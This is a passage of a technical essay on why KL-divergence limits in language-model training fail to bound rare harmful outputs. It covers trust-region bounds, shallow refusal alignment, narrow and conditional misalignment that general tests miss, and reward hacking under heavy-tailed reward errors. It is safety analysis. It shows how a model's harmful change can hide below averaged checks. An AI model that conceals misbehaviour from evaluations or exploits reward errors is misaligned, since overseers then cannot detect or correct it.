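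These sums can get large. If a model writes 400 tokens in each of 50 turns, it writes 20,000 tokens in the session. At 0.001 nats per token, a tenth of the figure in the table, the session's divergence is 20 nats. That is more than enough to make a one-in-a-million event under the reference model certain, and almost enough for a one-in-a-billion event. A limit of 0.1 nats for the whole session would leave an average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token.

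A limit that holds at every token, whatever the preceding text, is stronger than a limit on the average, but how much it helps depends on how many chances the event has to occur. With a limit of 0.01 nats at every token, a policy can raise the probability of an event that is one in a million under the reference to at most 0.16 per cent if the first token alone determines whether it happens. If an agent could instead delete a database at any of 1,000 tokens, and the reference does so at each with a probability of one in a billion, the reference rate for the session is again about one in a million. Within the same limit, however, the policy can raise the probability at each token to about 0.08 per cent, which gives it a 55 per cent chance of deleting the database during the session.

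The same accumulation occurs in training agents. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on sessions that older versions of the model generated, and shows that the resulting error can grow with the drift summed over a whole session. Its method discards any session in which the average drift per token exceeds a threshold. It estimates drift using only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, and this estimate can't exceed the full KL divergence. The paper recommends a default threshold of 0.05 nats, but its reported experiments used between 0.001 and 0.01. In one long run, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates without this filter and kept improving with it. The filter uses an average so that it treats short and long sessions alike, but this makes it a very loose limit on total divergence. A session of 20,000 tokens can pass the strictest of these thresholds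 with an estimated total of 20 nats.

### Bounds on training error

Li and colleagues study how accumulated divergence affects a guarantee about training. In reinforcement learning, one copy of the model generates outputs and another learns from them. The two copies differ slightly even with identical weights, because developers use fast software for generation and separate software for training. They also differ because the learner has often been updated several times since the outputs were generated. Training therefore maximises a surrogate, which uses the generating copy's outputs to estimate how much the learner's expected reward has changed. A trust region is a limit on the divergence between the two copies that should keep this estimate reliable.

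Let δ be the largest per-token divergence at any point in any text, and let T be the output length. The surrogate's error is a sum over positions, and each term is at most 4√(δ/2) times the total variation distance between the texts the two copies produce before that position. The known bounds differ mainly in how they limit this distance.

The classical bound applies Pinsker's inequality at every token and adds the results, so the distance before token t is at most (t − 1)√(δ/2). The bound then adds a term that grows with t at each of the T positions, for a total of T(T − 1)δ, which grows as T². Li and colleagues first add the divergences with the chain rule, then apply Pinsker's inequality. The distance is then at most √((t − 1)δ/2), and the sum grows as T^(3/2). Their third bound uses the sequence-level divergence D for every position, which gives 2T√(δD). This grows as T if D stays the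 same as outputs get longer. If the divergence at every token equaled the limit δ, D would be Tδ and the bound would grow as T^(3/2) again.

Their worked example has 4,096 tokens, δ = 10⁻⁴ and rewards between 0 and 1. The last column below is calculated from their formulas with the other values held fixed.

| Bound | Error at 4,096 tokens | Falls below 1 for outputs shorter than about |
|---|---|---|
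| T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | 100 tokens |
| (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | 35.0 | 383 tokens |
| 2T√(δD), with D = 0.01 | 8.2 | 500 tokens |
| The same route, with total variation measured directly | 4.1 | 1,000 tokens |

The best bound is 409 times tighter than the classical one, but it is still vacuous (true but too loose to support the claim). Its error allowance is 4.1, so the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 before the bound guaranteed any improvement, and no real gain can exceed 1. The two lowest figures also assume that the models differ at few tokens, since D = 0.01 averages only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token. With the T^(3/2) bound, δ must be below about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the result to be informative at 4,096 tokens.

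Trust Region Masking drops an entire output from training if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average divergence across the output instead. Both kept training stable on mathematics problems, with thresholds of 0.05 for the maximum and 0.001 for the average. The 0.05 threshold is more than 17,000 times the largest value at which the T^(3/2) bound is informative for a 4,096-token output, so the stability is an experimental result that the theory does not explain.

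None of these bounds directly limits the probability of a harmful event. If the reward were 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, the expected reward would equal that probability, and the bounds would apply to it. But the error would be additive, as with Pinsker's inequality, and even an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

Li and colleagues also put the copy that generates the text first in the divergence. If that copy is the reference, the divergence is KL(reference‖policy), and the ceiling on the policy's probability of a rare event does not depend on how rare the event is. A maximum of 10⁻⁴ nats per token over 4,096 tokens allows a total of 0.41 nats, so the policy could give a probability of up to 34 per cent to an event that the reference almost never produces. In the usual order, KL(policy‖reference), the same total would allow up to 4.2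 per cent for an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference.

### Tighter limits for early tokens

Two methods from 2026 apply limits at individual tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce one of them, DPPO, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. DPPO blocks an update that would move a token's probability further from its old value if the next-token distribution has already shifted by more than a set amount, measured by an approximation to total variation distance or KL divergence. Qi, Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary clipping is too strict with rare tokens. For example, raising a token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ is a hundredfold change, which clipping would stop, but it moves less than a thousandth of the total probability.

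In the DPPO paper's experiments, DPPO trained more stably than the clipping methods, and relaxing the limit for low-probability tokens made learning faster. But this relaxation is a drawback for preventing rare harms, because a total variation limit of 0.15 at one position lets a token with almost no probability reach 15 per cent.

DPPO uses the same threshold at every position. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that early tokens need tighter limits, because a change at token t in an output of T tokens alters the context for all T − t tokens that follow. The paper's bound on the surrogate's error weights each token's divergence in proportion to T − t. In an output of 1,000 tokens, the first token's divergence therefore gets about 100 times as much weight as the 990th's.

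Their method, CPPO, changes DPPO in two ways. First, the threshold at each token rises steadily from a base value to 1.25 times that value by the end. Second, a cumulative budget compares the total divergence so far with an allowance that grows at each token. For one model, they used a base threshold of 0.15 and an allowance of 0.015 per token. With these values, and ignoring the position weights, the allowance after 20 tokens is 0.3. If the divergences so far add up to 0.4, they exceed the allowance by 0.1, and the next token's threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

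Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The baseline method, GRPO, uses clipping. The table shows each method's best average score, in per cent, within the same number of training steps.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
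| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO's lead was largest on the model with the longest outputs, which fits the argument about T − t, but that model was also the largest. A test on Qwen3-1.7B supports the argument more directly. When Mao and colleagues assigned the same thresholds to positions at random, performance fell below that of the ordered version. Each of the two changes also beat DPPO when used alone.

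These results are about learning mathematics, and they don't transfer to the ceiling on a rare event's probability. The chain rule has no factor of T − t, so a nat of divergence at the first token adds as much to the total as a nat at the last. Tighter limits on early tokens therefore lower the ceiling only if they lower the total. CPPO's cumulative budget doesn't hold the total to a fixed value, because the budget grows with the length of the output. The budget also restricts training updates and isn't enforced while the model generates text.

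### Where training puts the divergence

Early tokens matter for harm because they often determine whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. For both pairs, the per-token divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

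Those few tokens have a large effect on whether a response is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the same instructions. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

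The divergences in this study don't add up to a sequence-level figure, because the researchers measured them along harmful answers that the safety-trained model would rarely write. The study does suggest how little divergence a policy could need to lose its refusals if the safety-trained model were the reference. Suppose the reference starts to comply with some harmful request once in a thousand times, and usually keeps complying once it has started. A policy can make that opening certain and then follow the reference exactly, with a total divergence of 6.9 nats, all at the start. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.0069 nats per token.

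Protecting those tokens can help in ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, although the training data were harmless. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model on the first five tokens, the rate was 3.2 per cent and the summaries were almost as good. For Gemma, the same fine-tuning barely changed the rate, with or without the penalty. The test used 330 prompts, so a single harmful response adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate, and the experiment is informative about common failures but not rare ones.

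Young (2026) offers an explanation in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Training reduces expected harm by changing the probabilities of tokens that make harm more or less likely. Once the earlier text has settled whether the output counts as harmful, the next token can't change the harm score, so that position gives no training signal. Young proves this for all positions after the first k tokens when the output's harmfulness depends only on those k tokens. Young also shows that, when the training objective gives harm a small weight, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to how much that token reveals about the final harm score. This second result assumes that positions can change independently, but a real model uses the same weights at all of them. The analysis covers only a single response to a single prompt, not agents whose harmful actions come many turns later.

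Reinforcement learning on mathematics also concentrates its changes in a minority of output positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, along the trained models' own outputs. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions in one version and more than 98 per cent in the other. On average it was highest at the start and rose a little again near the end, but individual outputs had large changes scattered throughout.

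The few changed tokens accounted for most of the gain. The researchers let the base model write solutions and replaced its tokens with the trained model's only where the two models differed substantially. For the version with fewer changes, about 38 replacements per solution, or 4 per cent of tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8 to 25 per cent, matching the trained model. A model's overall behaviour can therefore change greatly while nearly all its next-token distributions stay the same.

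Newer safety training can spread the change to later tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that reason before they answer, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high at later tokens on safety prompts and low on general ones. If such a model can return to a refusal after a bad start, it completes harmful answers less often. Using it as the reference would then lower the ceiling only slightly, because the ceiling depends weakly on the reference rate.

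## How can a small average hide a large change on rare inputs?

Training code usually averages the KL divergence over many prompts, so a large change on a rare kind of prompt barely changes the average. Suppose the reference model refuses one kind of dangerous request 99.9 per cent of the time, and the updated model always complies. If one prompt in 10,000 is such a request and the two models are otherwise identical, the average divergence is 0.0007 nats.

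### Dividing the average by the frequency

Take any class of prompts that makes up a fraction f of the total. The average divergence over all prompts is

f · (average within the class) + (1 − f) · (average over the rest)

Neither part can be negative, so if the total is at most ε, the average divergence within the class is at most ε/f. It equals ε/f when the total is exactly ε and the models agree on every prompt outside the class.

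In the refusal example, the reference model complies with probability 0.001, so making compliance certain produces a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, on these prompts. Because they make up only one in 10,000 inputs, they add about 0.0007 nats to the average.

Some classes that matter for safety are this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05 per cent signs of suicidal thinking. An average divergence of 0.001 nats over all messages would allow 10 nats on the first group, or 2 nats on the second.

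The next table keeps the average KL divergence at 0.001 nats and varies the size of the input class. Within the class, the reference produces the harmful output once in 1,000 times. The policy differs from the reference only on inputs in this class, so the entire average comes from them.

| Share of prompts in the class | Divergence available to the class | Ceiling within the class | Harmful outputs as a share of all traffic |
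|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.001 nats | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.082% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 0.037% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 nat | 22% | 0.022% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 nats | 100% | 0.010% |

At this average, the policy can switch from near-certain refusal to certain compliance on any class of prompts rarer than about one in 6,900. At an average of 8 nats, the target in some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, it could do so on every prompt.

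### Harm overall and harm on a chosen prompt

As the class gets rarer, the ceiling within it rises but the class's contribution to total harm falls, as shown in the last two columns of the table.

The exact ceiling still applies to the harm rate across all traffic, because the average divergence over prompts equals the divergence between the two models' joint distributions over prompts and outputs. These are equal because users write the prompts, so each prompt has the same probability under both models and that probability cancels in the likelihood ratio.

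In the refusal example, the reference complies with a dangerous request about once in 10 million prompts overall. An average divergence of 0.0007 nats limits that overall rate to about one in 8,700. The updated model's actual rate is one in 10,000, which is close to the limit. It already complies with every dangerous request, so its rate can't rise further unless users send more of them. On a service with 10 million messages a day, the number of harmful answers rises from one a day to 1,000.

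This limit holds only for the mix of prompts used to measure the average. If the dangerous requests grow from one in 10,000 prompts to one in 100, the average divergence rises to 0.07 nats and the harm rate to one in 100, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer measured the average on training prompts that contain no such requests, their share f is zero and the average places no limit on how the model responds to them.

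A small average over ordinary traffic also doesn't limit the probability of harm on a prompt that someone chooses deliberately. A person who wants the dangerous answer would need about 1,000 attempts on average with the reference model, but only one with the updated model. The guarantee about total harm may be enough when each bad answer does only a little damage, but it is of little use for a nerve-agent recipe, where the main concern is one determined user.

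### No function of the average bounds the worst case

Li and colleagues prove that no formula converts a small average divergence into a finite limit on every prompt, even a weaker one. Specifically, no function of the sequence-level divergence bounds the largest per-token divergence across contexts for all pairs of models, where a context is a prompt together with the text generated so far.

The proof uses a single context that occurs with probability f. The KL divergence between the models is 1 nat in that context and zero in all others. The average divergence is therefore f nats, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the largest divergence stays at 1 nat.

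This example rules out any bound that shrinks to zero along with the average, but it is consistent with a constant bound of 1 nat. A small change to the construction rules out constant bounds too. If the models differ only at a context that occurs with probability ε/M, and differ there by M nats, the average is ε however large M is. The argument works for either order of the two models in the KL divergence, and if the context is a prompt with no generated text, it occurs equally often for both models.

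### Why training uses averages

Limiting the average KL divergence began as a practical substitute for limiting the maximum. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that a training method would improve a policy at every step if it took account of the largest KL divergence over all the situations the policy might face. They found a limit on this maximum "impractical to solve due to the large number of constraints", so they limited the average instead. The average worked about as well as the maximum in their experiments, which included simulated robots and Atari games. But they judged performance by total reward, which barely changes when the policy changes only in a situation that almost never arises.

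Later work on safety training added a second average. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 method, trains a cost model to score how harmful each answer is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the Safe RLHF objective as having a KL penalty averaged over prompts and a limit on the average cost over prompts and answers.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, answers with a harm score above zero count as unsafe, and a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the average limit although one of its two answers is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average score was acceptable although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit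 did not make it safer, but penalising each unsafe answer did.

KL divergence has a slight advantage over such a cost because it can't be negative. Prompts on which the model still matches the reference lower the average, but they can't cancel a change on other prompts.

### Can training produce such a narrow change?

The average KL divergence can be small even if a model changes completely on one rare topic and stays the same on others, but such a model might be hard to train. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from a single domain often causes emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly on unrelated topics, where ordinary tests would detect it.

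In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to confine a chat model's misalignment to medical advice. After they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. They then mixed in good advice on other topics. The general misalignment disappeared only at a ratio of 12 good examples to one bad, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

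A KL penalty worked where mixing had failed. Turner and colleagues trained a model on the bad medical advice while penalising its divergence from the original chat model on generated questions and answers in other domains, such as finance. The new model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Even on medical questions, the broadly misaligned models diverged from the original about twice as much as this model did, so its smaller divergence did not mean less medical harm.

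This result shows that narrow misalignment is possible with deliberately harmful training data, but it was fragile. With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the models became broadly misaligned again. Still, the penalty removed the misalignment that a general test would have caught and left the medical harm in place. The researchers deliberately excluded medical prompts from the penalty. A penalty averaged over all traffic would have nearly the same effect if medical prompts were rare, because changes on them would add very little to the average.

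*em-bad_medical-narrow*, an undated model card by cds-jb, describes a repeat on Qwen3-14B in which misalignment was less completely confined to medical questions. With the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 32.2 per cent of medical questions and 3.8 per cent of general ones. Without it, the rate on general questions was 23.8 per cent. Each rate comes from 400 answers to eight questions.

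The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts are used to compute it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the KL divergence on the harmful training data itself. Their penalty also prevented broad misalignment, but it stopped the models from learning the narrow harm.

### Narrow changes from ordinary data

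Narrow harm can also arise without harmful data or a KL penalty. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about the treatment of men and women at work and elsewhere. The models gave misaligned answers to between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent of these questions before this fine-tuning, and to between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent afterwards.

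General tests barely detected the change. For Qwen3-4B, one of the four, the rate on the gender questions rose from 0.6 to 34.4 per cent:

| Test of Qwen3-4B | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% | 34.4% |
| Emergent misalignment questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Bakman and colleagues built the gender questions to resemble the training examples and then made them harder, so 34 per cent is not an estimate for real users. They also did not measure KL divergence. The experiment does show that a model can change a great deal on one topic even when its training data contain nothing on that topic and nothing a safety filter would remove.

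Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on triggers in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful and shared a theme. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they reworded three of those questions to mention the theme, between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. They sampled 100 answers per question, so they could have seen no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even if the true rate were one in 1,000.

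Further training on harmless conversations reduced this kind of behaviour without eliminating it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its misalignment rate was close to zero under ordinary testing, but about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, with an instruction to format answers like code.

Even without a KL penalty, training can also concentrate its changes in a small share of an output's tokens. *Sparse but Critical* reports that one model trained without the penalty lost nearly all its gains in mathematics when researchers replaced about 10 per cent of its tokens with the base model's choices. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 44.8 per cent to below 8.5 per cent.

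### A limit on every prompt

The direct remedy is to limit the divergence on each prompt separately. With a limit of 0.1 nats on every prompt, the updated model in the refusal example could comply with at most 3.7 per cent of the dangerous requests, however rare they were. That is far better than 100 per cent but still 37 times the reference rate.

Enforcing such a limit is difficult because there are too many possible prompts to check. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that is safe on every prompt "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", even for a fixed dataset. Their method counts a safe answer's cost as zero instead of a negative number, so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones in the training average.

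A KL penalty could work the same way, applying only to the amount by which each prompt's divergence exceeds a limit. Small changes would then go unpenalised, but each prompt's penalty would still be weighted by how often the prompt occurs. In the refusal example, the divergence exceeds a limit of 0.1 nats by 6.8 nats on one prompt in 10,000, which again averages about 0.0007 nats. In Peng and colleagues' proof that their penalty is equivalent to a strict limit, the penalty's weight can grow without bound, but practical training has to stop at some finite weight.

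Sampling can also hide a change on rare inputs, because a batch of 1,000 random prompts contains no example of a one-in-10,000 class about 90 per cent of the time. In those batches, the penalty can't measure a change on that class, and the reward can't directly encourage one. But Bakman and colleagues' results show that training on one topic can alter behaviour on another, so behaviour on a class can change even when the batch contains no examples of it.

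Li and colleagues' method drops sampled outputs that break a per-token limit. They treat an acceptance rate near 100 per cent as evidence that the limit holds for all contexts. But if one output in 10,000 reached a context that broke the limit, the acceptance rate would still be 99.99 per cent. The check is useful for detecting common violations but gives almost no information about rare ones.

A strict limit would also block changes that developers want. Making a model refuse a request that it used to grant 99.9 per cent of the time requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats on that request, the same minimum as for the harmful change in the opposite direction. Kaczér and colleagues found that their KL penalty hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's.

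### Separate budgets for sensitive groups

A more practical approach is to collect prompts from each sensitive group and set a separate limit on the average divergence for each collection. The limit on the rest of the traffic can be looser, so the model can still learn new skills. In the refusal example, a limit of 0.001 nats on the dangerous requests alone would keep compliance with them below 0.27 per cent on average. A limit on the average over all traffic would have to be 10⁻⁷ nats to give the same protection.

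Turner and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this approach. Their penalty preserved the model's behaviour on the domains the penalty covered, even though the training data pushed the model towards general misalignment. The experiment also suggests that the penalty may not protect a sensitive group left out of the collection.

To build the collection, we need a way to recognise the group. OpenAI runs separate tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, partly because such conversations are too rare in ordinary traffic to measure well. It also warns that a detector for something this rare may flag more false cases than real ones. If a detector finds every message from a one-in-10,000 group but also flags 1 per cent of all other messages, only about one flagged message in 100 is genuine. A budget of 0.001 nats averaged over the flagged messages would then allow up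 to about 0.1 nats on the genuine ones, and the ceiling would rise from 0.27 to 3.7 per cent.

An average over a broad group of inputs can hide a large change on rare ones, just as an average over all inputs can. Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the privacy failures they had induced by adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the training set, which annotators had marked as safe across 19 categories of harm. These didn't reliably help, but examples from the affected domain did. The evidence is indirect because they added training data instead of setting a KL budget, but it suggests that groups need to be quite specific.

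Developers may not be able to list all the groups of inputs in advance. In some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, instructions that merely resembled those used in training triggered the unwanted behaviour, including some with the opposite meaning. A developer who grouped inputs by subject, such as weapons or medical advice, would have had no reason to include these instructions.

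## Will training find the harmful outputs that the limit leaves open?

The ceiling describes the worst policy that a KL limit allows, but training optimizes for high reward. If the reward model scores nerve-agent recipes below refusals, training makes the recipes rarer and the policy stays far below the ceiling. The ceiling becomes relevant when the reward model mistakenly gives a rare harmful output a high score and training makes that output more likely.

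### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that, for any policy π,

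average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

A hard KL budget leads to the same formula, with β set by the budget. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimizing the divergence while achieving a given average reward also leads to this formula.

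If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e^(r/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no likelihood ratio can exceed e^(1/β) at the optimum. With β = 0.1 this factor is 22,026, so an event with a reference rate of one in a million can reach about 2.2 per cent. With β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and the bound no longer limits the probability of such an event.

The worst case is a reward of 1 for every harmful output and 0 for everything else. The optimum then gives the harmful event a probability of

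q = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

| Coefficient β | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest q for p = 1 in a million | Highest q for p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

This optimum multiplies the probability of every harmful output by one factor and that of every other output by another, as does the policy that reaches the ceiling. With β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the optimum's divergence is 0.19 nats, for which the ceiling is 2.2 per cent. If the reward favours only the harmful event, perfect optimisation therefore makes that event as probable as the divergence allows.

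Usually many harmless outputs also get a high reward, so the change in the odds of harm depends on the gap between the scores. If harmful outputs score g points more than all others, the optimum multiplies the odds of harm by e^(g/β). If ordinary answers score 0.8, harmful ones score 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise only 7.4-fold. If harmful outputs score lower than the rest, g is negative and the odds fall.

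The effect of a coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. It also depends on whether the code adds up the penalty over tokens or averages it. If the code averages over 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.0001 on the whole output, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the likelihood ratio becomes e^10,000. Pan and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 in their comparison runs. With the same reward range, that would allow a ratio of e^100, or about 10⁴³.

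*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, training with a bad enough checker produces a policy that gives only wrong answers. Any positive penalty weight β prevents this, but the share of wrong answers can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as β shrinks.

### Nearly optimal is not enough

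The bound on the likelihood ratio holds only at the exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach. By the identity in the proof, a policy's objective falls short of the best value by β · KL(π‖π*), so a policy that falls short by 0.01 with β = 0.1 is 0.1 nats from the optimum. Suppose the reward doesn't favour some harmful event, and the optimum gives it a probability of one in a million. By the exact ceiling, a policy 0.1 nats away can give it a probability of up to 1.2 per cent.

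To guarantee that the event is at most twice as likely as under the optimum, training would have to come within 4 × 10⁻⁸ reward points of the optimum. The sampling noise in any training run is far larger than that.

Some training code doesn't optimize toward this optimum. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt, estimates the divergence from sampled tokens and adds it to the loss. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, when the samples come from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty is that of KL(reference‖policy) rather than KL(policy‖reference). According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation has this problem, with an estimator that gives the right divergence on average but a biased gradient. The paper recommends putting the KL term in the reward instead of the loss.

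For rare harms the difference is large. In the opposite direction, a policy that gives a very rare event probability q pays a penalty of about −β ln(1 − q). If the event earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the objective is q + β ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1 − β. With β = 0.1 the optimum therefore produces the harmful event 90 per cent of the time, however rare it was under the reference, compared with 2.2 per cent for a one-in-a-million event in the usual direction. (This calculation leaves out the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group.)

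### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The bound on the likelihood ratio also requires rewards to have an upper limit, and many reward models have none. Kwa and colleagues studied this case, treating the measured reward as an output's true quality plus an error and asking whether a KL limit keeps the error from dominating.

Whether training finds these harmful outputs depends on how quickly higher rewards become rarer under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

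The proof constructs such a policy. If P is the reference's probability of a reward above a high threshold t, the policy raises that probability to c/t and keeps the relative probabilities the same among outputs above the threshold and among the rest. Each output above the threshold has a reward of more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(c/(tP)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so however large c is, the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain in reward doesn't shrink.

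For example, suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, which gives an average reward of 1.5. Let the policy raise this probability to t^(−0.8):

| Threshold t | Reference's probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | 6 | 0.057 nats |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 nats |
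| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 nats |

The policy matches the reference almost all the time, so the divergence is tiny and true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference's as the divergence goes to zero. The policy then has an enormous measured reward but is no better than the model before training. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

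The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a divergence penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. They worry more about training with a cap on divergence. They argue that once most of the reward comes from rare extreme outputs, a policy can gain more by sacrificing ordinary quality than by making those outputs less frequent.

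They also prove that lowering β makes the optimum's true quality rise without limit if error and true quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. For example, if quality and error are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, the optimum raises the average of each by 1/β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero. With β = 0.5, both averages rise by two standard deviations, so half the measured gain is real.

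Independence between error and true quality is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. In one of their examples, errors occur only on outputs of middling quality, where they vary more than quality does. Selecting for higher and higher measured reward then picks middling outputs with large errors, so true quality stops improving even though error and quality both have light tails.

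### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024. The scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model but were ambiguous for random tokens. If a policy produced the highest-scoring sequence from their search, described earlier, 1 per cent of the time, the average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues concluded that current reward models appeared light-tailed, but noted that a better search might find worse sequences.

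Tail estimates of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of four models' outputs on 30,000 prompts each and estimated the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. The first estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. But the toxicity classifier's scores can't exceed 1, and many were just below 1. After a transformation that removed this upper bound, the index was between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. Zhou studied toxicity scores rather than reward errors, but considers the finding of Kwa and colleagues consistent with the corrected results. Kwa and colleagues did not run the same stability checks.

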